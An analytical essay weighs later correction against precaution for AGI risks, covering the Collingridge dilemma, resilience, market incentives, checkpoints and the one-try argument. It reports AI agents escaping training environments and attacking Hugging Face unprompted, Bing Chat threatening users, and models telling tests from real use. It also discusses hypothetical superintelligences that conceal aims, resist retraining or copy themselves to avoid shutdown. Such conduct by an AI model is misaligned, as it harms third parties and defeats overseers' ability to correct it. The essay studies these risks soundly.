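# Can AGI risks be handled as they appear? The case for later correction, the case for precaution, and the dispute among technology leaders

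## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders have warned that it could do grave harm. The dispute is about when society should deal with that harm.

When a technology may cause grave harm, people disagree about whether society should act before the harm or after its first signs. One side favours later correction, which means letting the technology develop, watching for harms and fixing them as they appear, as engineers and governments did with cars and aircraft. The other side favours precaution, which means restricting a technology, or preparing for it, before anyone has proved that it does harm. People on this side argue that some AI harms would be impossible to undo, or would come too fast for anyone to respond. Elon Musk and Mark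 Zuckerberg were disagreeing at least partly about this when Musk called in 2017 for rules on AI before it did damage, and Zuckerberg called talk of AI doomsday irresponsible.

Definitions of AGI vary, and any claim about when it will arrive depends on which one is used. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than "most". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The companies closest to either are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models of their time.

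Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Much of the worry is that a very capable system will turn out to be badly aligned and people will lose control of it, with no clear way to regain it. The most extreme form of this worry is existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Misuse can also cause grave harm without any misalignment, for example if someone builds a biological weapon with a model's help.

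### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known statements of precaution come from environmental policy, and they respond to a history of waiting too long to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time there was proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

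The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration. Under it, when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government that accepts this may still wait for other reasons, such as that the measure costs too much or the threat seems far-fetched. The strong form dates from the 1998 Wingspread conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed that whoever proposes a risky activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

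Applied to AI, the weak form would let a government demand safety tests of new models before anyone has shown that a model can cause mass deaths. The strong form would require a lab to show that its model is safe before releasing it, or even before training it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the developer has to prove safety only to some threshold, so critics are wrong when they take the rule, as they often do, as a demand for certainty, which no developer could meet. The hard question is where to set the threshold. New medicines already reach the market under a rule of this kind, though slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, puts a drug's typical passage through the regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years. But the rule also gives companies a reason to study the safety of their products, which they have a reason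 to avoid if products count as safe until proven otherwise.

Weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle can be seen as regions on a scale. Alan Randall, who studies risk management, gives a general form in which society should apply a remedy more potent than R once the evidence for a threat is stronger than E and the threat is more serious than T. Two people can accept this and still disagree completely about AI because one of them sets E much higher. Randall adds that E and T can be lower when the remedy itself is likely to produce more evidence, which matters a good deal for AI. EPRS (2015), a paper from the European Parliament's research service, found no universally accepted definition of the principle and reported that most experts think it does not by itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

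Decision theory offers a stricter reading. Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is hard to defend as a general rule. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, a decision-maker following maximin must choose the first, giving up a possible 15 to raise the worst outcome from 5 to 6. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore confines the rule to cases where nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the decision-maker cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. AI only partly fits these conditions. Probability estimates are poor and extinction is unacceptable, but many people care a great deal about the gains that restraint would postpone, and they disagree about how realistic the threat is.

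Slowing AI could also do harm, for example by delaying cures. If so, a crude precautionary principle forbids both building AI and slowing it, which leaves no permitted option. The philosopher Daniel Steel responds with a consistency test, under which a version of the principle may recommend a measure only if that same version does not also recommend against it.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

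In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem of timing in terms that people still quote. While a technology is young, society could change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). In his example, the car's design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Once the damage was obvious, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them as well.

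Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict a technology's effects, so he advised people to make decisions they could easily correct. A decision passes his test if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can repair that damage quickly and cheaply. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, for monitoring and for spare options, and a developer who can predict nothing cannot know how much of it to buy. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring car exhaust. Croy answers this objection by arguing that ignorance comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. That seems right, and it means the dilemma depends on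 how much people can foresee and how soon.

Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, recasts the dilemma as a tension between knowledge of a risk and the legal, political and managerial capacity to control it. Parson judges the past forty years fairly positively, because regulators usually lagged and then caught up. But Parson counts this as success only on the assumption that nature undergoes no sudden collapses or irreversible changes in the meantime. Parson also lists AI among the hard cases, because the term covers so many different capabilities and uses.

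The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" similar to Collingridge's problem. AI capabilities can advance rapidly before researchers have gathered much evidence about the risks. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. Governments that wait for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, or may even find that mitigation has become impossible, whereas Collingridge described late control as expensive and slow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted this framing, and Bengio and colleagues kept it in 2026, adding reasons why the evidence lags. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

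*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the evidence at issue in the dilemma arrives only if somebody collects and publishes it, not simply with time. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in early 2023, the company patched the product but never published a report about what went wrong. A government that wants evidence before it requires disclosure may be waiting for evidence that only disclosure would produce. Casper and colleagues therefore want regulation to start with information, and they list 15 policy goals for finding and studying risks. This proposal applies Randall's point about remedies that generate evidence.

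The people they criticise worry instead about costly rules built on guesses. The investor Martin Casado wants to keep existing regulation until researchers understand the marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. The camps disagree less than the polemics suggest, since a duty to report incidents requires little commitment from anyone. Casper and Bommasani both belonged to the writing group of the 2026 international report.

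### Four positions

Arguments about timing get mixed up with arguments about whether there is any danger. At least four positions are in play:

1. The risk is not real.
2. The risk is real, but people can fix it later.
3. Society should prepare now and act when agreed danger signs appear.
4. Society should slow or stop AI development now.

*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collected reactions to that year's warnings about extinction. Some critics denied the danger; the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called existential risk a "fantasy". Others complained that the warnings drew attention away from present harms, or that companies were using them to avoid regulation, and both complaints could be valid even if the danger is real.

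Later correction is easily confused with denying the danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers three arguments for setting existential risk aside and finds none compelling. One of them, the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument, is that humanity will have several separate opportunities to prevent a catastrophe. Someone can make this argument while fully accepting the danger, so it belongs with later correction. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives a legal version, in which innovation proceeds "unless and until it demonstrably causes harm" and the law keeps a large role in responding afterwards.

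People who want to prepare now and act on triggers rely on conditional commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a stated danger sign appears. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and such documents typically take this form. Amodei describes a similar sequence for legislation. In 2023 and 2024 the shape of the risks was unclear, so Anthropic settled on transparency laws, which would show when the risks became definite. By June 2026 Amodei judged that they had, and asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and government power to block their release, with tougher measures in reserve. Anthropic didn't start with binding rules partly because of its own experience. Amodei warns that when a list of safety requirements is fixed in advance, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are missing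 from the list.

People who want to slow or stop AI development now think the triggers would come too late, or that nobody would honour them. Some want a halt, while others want pacing, a deliberate slowing of capability growth so that safety work can keep up. The March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" said that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", which is close to the strong precautionary principle.

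What follows is about the three positions that grant the danger and differ over when to act.

### What later correction needs

Collingridge's test and Parson's point about the capacity to act together give four conditions for later correction: the harm is visible early, someone is able and willing to fix it, the damage done in the meantime is recoverable, and there is enough time. These conditions depend on one another, because people must notice the harm, agree on a response and carry it out before the harm becomes irreversible, meaning that no amount of money or effort could undo it within a relevant period. Earlier warning can make up for a slow political response, up to a point.

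The direct evidence on the visibility of risks comes from records of AI incidents and the results of safety tests. The hope is for warning shots, which are limited failures that reveal a larger danger before it causes harm. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, at least for rare and severe failures. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

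Whether someone can and will fix a harm depends partly on the technology. A lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It also depends on politics and incentives, for which the useful evidence is the history of earlier technologies, surveys of what the public wants, and what companies and legislatures did after executives warned of the risks.

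Recoverability is the hardest condition to test. Every road death is irreversible for the person who dies, yet societies have recovered from the harm cars caused and learned from it. This capacity is called resilience, and the worst harms from AGI might or might not leave a society with it. There are no past cases to count. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that estimates of AGI risk are not meaningful; defenders of precaution can reply that for this kind of harm, the data would come only with the harm itself. That leaves expert judgement, analogy and formal models. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Developing is risky because the technology is irreversible, while waiting delays benefits that impatient people want sooner. Restraint now preserves the option of stopping later if society learns that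 the technology is too dangerous. The paper nonetheless concludes that the 2023 letter was premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot. Such hindsight is much better evidence about harms that appear early than about a harm that only a far more capable system could cause.

Evidence on how much time there would be for correction comes from measurements of AI progress and from forecasts. Bengio and colleagues considered a range of outcomes plausible by 2030, from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration if AI begins to speed up AI research. In the strong version of this, recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI. That would directly affect takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Amodei observes that models took only four years to go from struggling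 with a single line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI firms, while Congress can take several years to act. A takeoff lasting months would leave very little time for later correction even if the other conditions held, while one lasting decades would leave about as much time as there was with the car.

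## The argument for correcting risks as they appear

People who want to deal with AI's harms as they appear think harms are hard to predict and early restrictions hurt people too. They also expect that when something goes wrong, someone will have the time and motive to fix it. The doubts about prediction and restriction are much older than worry about AGI. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley who died in 1993, raised them about chemicals and nuclear power.

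### Trial and error

Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), starts from the claim that nobody knows in advance which course is safe. A rule meant to protect people may harm them, and the people who wrote it often find out only afterwards. He concludes that society has to search for safety by trying things, letting small things go wrong and learning from them. The opposite policy, "trial without error", bars a technology until someone has solved the problems it will create.

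In the encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety*, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky distinguish two approaches to risk, anticipation and resilience. To anticipate a harm well, a regulator has to know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and which remedy will prevent it without making something else worse. A resilient society holds general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and working organisations, which it can use to deal with problems that nobody predicted. Resilience requires much less prediction but much more growth, so a safety rule that slows growth may leave people less safe.

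Wildavsky and Wildavsky write that "a little richer is a lot safer". They cite an estimate by Peter Huber that for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The estimate is a shaky basis for policy, since people who earn more differ from others in more than their income. But restricting a technology clearly can have victims, who are hard to see because they die of things the technology would have prevented had it not been delayed. Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* but still takes this concern seriously, as Amodei's father died of a disease for which a cure arrived just a few years later.

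San Francisco wrote a version of the precautionary principle into law in 2003. Wildavsky and Wildavsky object that it lets the city skip the comparison that matters, between a rule's health benefits and its health harms. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the advocacy group the Competitive Enterprise Institute, states Wildavsky's test more bluntly: regulations must save more people than they kill. This objection applies less to the Rio Declaration, whose version of the principle covers only cost-effective measures.

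Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in 1979, Wildavsky had to explain why it did not refute his article on the danger of avoiding risk. In his letter *Trial Without Error* (1979), he replied that discovering that accidents happen suggests risk is part of life. That is true, but it doesn't show how large an error a society can survive and learn from. Wildavsky is more careful in *Searching for Safety*, where he agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm and claims only that resilience is usually better. A defender of precaution could accept that and reply that AGI is one of the exceptions.

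The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applied Wildavsky's book to AI after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on AI safety. AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) relies on what Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, which holds that a system stays stable because its parts take risks, and that without those risks the whole can't adapt to new dangers. The post concludes that open-source AI should be a cornerstone of AI safety. This seems too quick, because the rule works when a failure stays in the part where it began, as when one badly run restaurant closes. Copies of an open-weight model spread and can't be recalled, so a dangerous flaw in one would not stay in one part of the system.

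### Slow diffusion and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed the argument furthest for AI itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. A better method in the lab changes little until companies build products with it, people start using those products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each step limits the pace of change, which gives regulators and institutions time to adapt.

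The evidence is best where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still use decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for caution is that complex models fail in ways that testers miss. A tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in tests by its maker, Epic, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis.

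They also contrast two systems that improve by practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving again, but this has taken more than two decades because a crash can kill someone.

Use outside such areas has also been lighter than the headlines suggest. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These figures are old, but the general picture was still reasonably accurate in the spring of 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson, who considers AI far more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor do, agreed with them that growth and employment looked as they would if AI were a normal technology.

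*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, since a transformation can be slow and still be of a new kind. This objection matters less to the question of timing than it might seem, because correcting risks later mainly requires change to be slow. It matters more if people cannot reverse this new kind of change, however gradually it comes.

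Misuse is a more serious problem for the argument, because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They explain that their argument about slow diffusion concerned jobs. On misuse, they argue that defenders can use the same AI as attackers and often have advantages, such as deeper access to the systems they protect.

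The 2025 essay also assumes that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and the attack was unrelated to their task. Slow adoption by hospitals and offices could not have delayed the attack. Amodei acknowledges that the damage was minimal, so the incident is better evidence that harm can start during development than of how severe it will be.

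Narayanan, the best-known advocate of the normal-technology view, has since attached a condition to the argument. In a keynote talk published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he calls the framework correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In another 2026 note, he argues that people keep control as long as AI research still needs them for work that is hard to specify as a task, and that they can lose it with full recursive self-improvement. He is therefore open to acting in advance on this one development, which he thinks is arguably a better target for regulation than thresholds of computing power.

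Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a policy of resilience, partly because they see weaknesses in the alternative of keeping dangerous capabilities scarce. Governments could at least partly enforce limits on nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. AI has no such bottleneck, since its core techniques are well known and, by Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate, publicly available models trail the best ones by months at most. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to capable models, and perhaps research. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, all these restrictions could fail at once.

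Supporters of correcting risks as they appear would rather strengthen defenses where harm would happen. An attacker with AI advice still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn practical skills to make a biological weapon, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

An obvious objection is that governments are not doing enough to build resilience, and a defence that has not been built is no reason to worry less about the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that governments are doing too little. They call the US record on resilience underwhelming and blame a policy process full of veto points. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still described resilience as the most neglected defence. Kapoor and Narayanan reply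 that restriction gains only a few months, so governments will need resilience anyway. They accept that evaluations before release could give defenders useful time to prepare.

The two sides could probably agree on many resilience measures. Narayanan and Kapoor sort these measures into four groups, three of which would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. Those three include early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth includes open models and wide access to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the measures in this group might make a superintelligence harder to control, but still recommend them, cautiously and with readiness to change course.

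### Competition, liability and customers

Later correction also requires someone who wants to make it. The economist Robin Hanson expects that competition and the law will usually give people that motive. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines many firms selling AI systems of similar ability, which improve gradually. People mostly help and harm each other through relations such as employer and employee or landlord and tenant, and competition limits the harm, since a tenant with a bad landlord can move. Hanson expects the same limits to hold as AI systems take over these roles, because the systems will have rivals and people will have AI advisers.

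If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending cars to passengers, the firm will notice and replace it. An AI that runs a whole firm or an army and stops obeying its owners could do more damage. But human managers and generals sometimes disobey too, and Hanson thinks the usual safeguards against such coups mostly suffice. Where a loss of control could hurt bystanders, as with a car or a nuclear plant, he would rely on liability insurance. He also sees little point in working out how to control AI long before anyone knows how it will do the tasks where control matters. Controlling past systems has usually depended on knowing such details.

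This argument depends on gradual progress. Hanson has long debated that point with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sudden jumps. Even if progress is gradual, the argument has a gap. Hanson is not much worried about other people losing control of their firms, because he thinks they bear most of the harm themselves. But when OpenAI lost control of its agents, the agents attacked another company. Hanson could reasonably answer that liability exists for such cases, and that OpenAI could pay for damage on that scale.

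The incident also bears on Hanson's view that it is implausible that AI systems would all join forces against the checks that competition provides. The agents cooperated closely and, by Amodei's account, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. They all came from one company, so their cooperation doesn't show that Hanson is wrong about systems from rival firms, but it is a reason to test his assumption.

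In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg made a simpler version of the market argument. He argued that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so labs have a strong incentive to align them. This argument has some merit. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Meta delayed its agent Muse over safety and security concerns without first asking its rivals to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that badly controlled AI will usually make too many errors to be good business.

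Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads on safety and has done well in the market. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise, which deployed its cars aggressively, was due to shut down in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results, but also say Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. So the example is better evidence that markets reward safety when a regulator is also involved than that they do so alone.

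Customers punish harms that they suffer themselves and can trace to the product. They have much less reason to punish harm to other people. A criminal who wants help with phishing emails is best served by an agent that obeys, so alignment with the customer is part of the danger in that case. Harms can also be hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market has arguably failed to align social media companies' revenue with the good of society, partly because it is hard to show which harms the product caused.

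They add that races to cut corners on safety have been extremely common across industries, and that these races end once regulation makes companies bear the costs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly argues that an unregulated race among the frontier labs for market share and investors' cash is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Karpf does not think the race is inevitable, since regulation shapes what the market rewards.

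The incentive also weakens when the possible loss is larger than the company's value. Suppose a company is worth V and each year has a probability p of causing a loss L. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would have reason to spend up to p × L a year to remove the risk. But it can't lose more than it owns, so when L is larger than V, it has a financial reason to spend only up to p × V. As an illustration, removing a 1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss is worth $100 billion a year to society, but a company worth $1 trillion would have reason to spend only $10 billion. Insurance closes some of this gap, up to what insurers can pay, but it couldn't compensate anyone for human extinction.

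In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of that size would bankrupt most companies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if a firm is powerful enough, its eventual failure is little consolation because "it might take down civilization with it". They would respond by keeping power dispersed so that no firm becomes that powerful. This should help when the damage depends on how many people use a firm's product, but it would help less if a small developer could cause a catastrophe with a single system.

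### Learning from released models

OpenAI's doctrine of iterative deployment is a form of later correction. The company releases a series of gradually more capable systems, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies what it learns to the next release. The steps are supposed to be small enough for society to adapt to each one. A good reason for this approach is that users quickly find problems that testers miss. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the developers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a handful of turns, and the chatbot behaved erratically in long ones.

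The doctrine works only if the steps are small and the harm appears after release, at a scale people can handle. Competition encourages larger steps, because a company that is falling behind has a reason to release more capable systems sooner. Some harm also occurs before release. A more gradual release schedule would not have prevented the 2026 hacks, because the models that carried them out had escaped from training environments, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

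A deceptive system would be a harder case, since it could behave well through all the small steps and cause harm only once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on, partly by examining a model's internals. They also argue that organisations let a system make consequential decisions only after it has done well in less critical work. This is a good reason not to fear an AI that takes its instructions too literally, because it would fail early and visibly, but a weaker reason not to fear one that can tell when the stakes are low. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

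A related argument is that safety researchers learn little from weak models and should wait for stronger ones. Amodei says that calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense, asking "what would you do with the extra time?" Models at that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. In his view, slowing down to study their alignment risks would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

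By September 2026 Amodei had reached the opposite conclusion from the same premise. He argued that current models offer "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. The argument for waiting no longer applies once models are good enough to learn from, and Amodei believes they are.

The argument that alignment experiments needed better models was never a complete case against slowing down in 2023, because the time could also have been used for other work. Amodei now adds that pacing would allow more public deliberation, which is surely good. That deliberation could have happened in 2023 without better models, as could training inspectors and writing rules for reporting incidents.

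The period in which models are both worth studying and still safe to study may also be too short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years. If so, waiting for better models used up years that alignment research needed, though research on weak models might not have been useful in those years either.

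### Checkpoints

Some people are willing to deal with AGI risks as they appear because they think a catastrophe would take many steps and humanity could stop at any of them. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggests avoiding the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer by not building one. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would at first depend on people for energy and computer chips, so it would want to preserve humanity. They say it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and people would have many chances to reconsider before building one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested in 2016 that humans would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

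*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and six other philosophers and researchers, reconstructs this as an argument with five checkpoints. At the first four, people decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy and whether to give the system access to weapons of mass destruction. At the fifth, they can still shut the system down if it becomes a threat. The argument's key premise is that people can intervene at any checkpoint.

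Swoboda and colleagues think that most of these checkpoints come too late, because the superintelligence already exists by then. A system that far exceeds people at planning and persuasion could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion and break into military networks without anyone granting it access. It would also predict attempts to shut it down, and could copy itself elsewhere beforehand.

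They find the decision whether to build it more promising, but only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate to prevent it. They doubt people will recognise the danger, because new abilities have appeared unexpectedly in frontier models and tools for interpreting a model's inner workings can give plausible but misleading results. They also doubt people will cooperate, because no lab joined the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, even though the profits at stake were still limited.

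The criticism of the later checkpoints follows almost directly from its definition of superintelligence, since a system that is better than people at nearly everything will by assumption get around those checkpoints. A defender of later correction can reply that AI may first go through a long period of being dangerous enough to alarm people but too weak to defeat them. That period might contain most of the useful checkpoints, and a sharp division into before and after superintelligence leaves it out. Its length would depend on the speed of takeoff.

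The chance of stopping also depends on whether the checkpoints would fail separately or together. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 50% chance of stopping at each of five checkpoints. If the chances are independent, the probability that they stop at none is about 3%. But competition between companies, or a shared failure to see the danger, could make several checkpoints fail at once. If all five always succeed or fail together, the probability of stopping at none is 50%.

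### When waiting pays

Hanson also favors waiting because money invested now, instead of spent on analysis, will pay for far more analysis later. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, examined this kind of choice in a 2014 paper, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He argues that people see distant threats poorly, as if nearsighted, so anyone who starts early may work on the wrong risk, or on the right one in the wrong way. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time would have less than a tenth of the value of research done later.

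Ord also gave reasons to do some work early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course sooner. Training and recruitment bring benefits for longer if they start earlier, and some research requires a long series of stages, each dependent on the one before. He therefore favoured building up general resources first and doing most of the direct research later.

Ord offered no formula, but a simple one captures much of the problem. Suppose someone can spend a sum on safety work now, or invest it and spend it after a delay of T years. Let r be the yearly return on the investment, and let k be the gain in effectiveness, meaning how much more each unit of money achieves later because people know more. Let q be the chance that the window has closed by then, so that the work can no longer prevent the harm. Waiting wins if

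(1 + r)^T × k × (1 − q) > 1

If r = 5%, T = 10 years and k = 2 (illustrative numbers, not estimates), the money grows by a factor of about 1.63, and the gain in effectiveness raises this to 3.26. Waiting is then better unless q is above about 69%, a wide margin in its favour.

The threshold for q falls to about 39% if later work is no more effective than early work (k = 1), and rises to about 94% with the tenfold gain that Ord thought plausible for specific research. If people postpone the work without setting the money aside, the return r is zero, and with k = 2 waiting is better only while q is below 50%. Casper and colleagues argue that people learn more about a risk only if somebody collects the evidence, so k does not rise just because time passes.

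The chance that the window closes grows with the delay. If the annual chance is constant, a 69% chance over ten years corresponds to about 11% a year. When Ord wrote, the median estimate in a survey of 174 experts was that roughly human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. At that time, the chance q that the window would close during a ten-year wait was fairly small, so postponing specific research made sense.

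Someone who shares Amodei's fear about the next 6 to 12 months and expects irreversible harm to follow within a few years would put q for a ten-year wait close to 1. At q = 95% and a 5% return, later work would have to be more than 12 times as effective as work done now to justify waiting. Reasonable estimates of r and k differ somewhat, but estimates of q differ far more, so the dispute over waiting is largely about q.

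## The argument from irreversible harm

The case for acting early rests mainly on harms that would leave nobody able to correct them. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover. A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrific, but he classed it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. Humanity could not recover from an existential disaster, and for such risks he called the usual approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it "unworkable".

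Bostrom also explained why people rely on that approach anyway. They have been through epidemics, earthquakes, wars and car accidents many times, and that experience shaped their attitudes and institutions. They have no such experience with existential risks. Bostrom's earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody could have tested that safely. Physicists had to calculate the answer, and they understood nuclear reactions well enough to do it.

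Bostrom's claim, read literally, is only that humanity can't learn from its own extinction. It may still be able to learn from smaller failures of the same kind, as governments have learned from false nuclear alarms. A defender of later correction can accept Bostrom's claim and expect the smaller failures to come first. Advocates of precaution therefore also need to argue that the smaller failures will teach people too little.

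### One try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, and Soares is its president. They argue that while an AI system is too weak to defeat people, its developers can watch it fail and retrain it. In their view, someone will eventually build a system that could stop people from correcting it if its aims were wrong. Alignment methods would have to work on that system the first time, though developers would have tested them only on systems that people could still correct.

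*The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its position, gives reasons to expect those tests to mislead. It argues that many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence don't appear naturally in weaker systems. A system that pursues a goal also has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because they would make it less likely to be achieved. A weak system can do little to resist, but a strong one might conceal its aims or disable the people trying to retrain it. MIRI compares testing such a system to judging whether someone can be trusted with great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

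The book also compares alignment to three kinds of engineering, as summarised in Kraus's (2025) review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Defects in a space probe often show up only after launch. A nuclear reaction can escalate faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to hold against an intelligent attacker who looks for unusual cases. Kraus replies that other analogies make the problem look easier, since nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while today's AI developed from mostly harmless chat assistants. The analogies help explain what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is.

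*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post by an alignment researcher, gives a more direct reply. The researcher expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat longer tasks. If these models tended to act covertly towards aims of their own, the tendency should cause failures of growing size well before any model could kill everyone. People might explain those failures away, but then humanity would have missed many chances, rather than having had only one.

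The same post argues that AI will pass human level in different skills at different times, so no single moment separates ordinary AI from superhuman AI. A system could then be extraordinary at mathematics but nowhere near able to defeat humanity.

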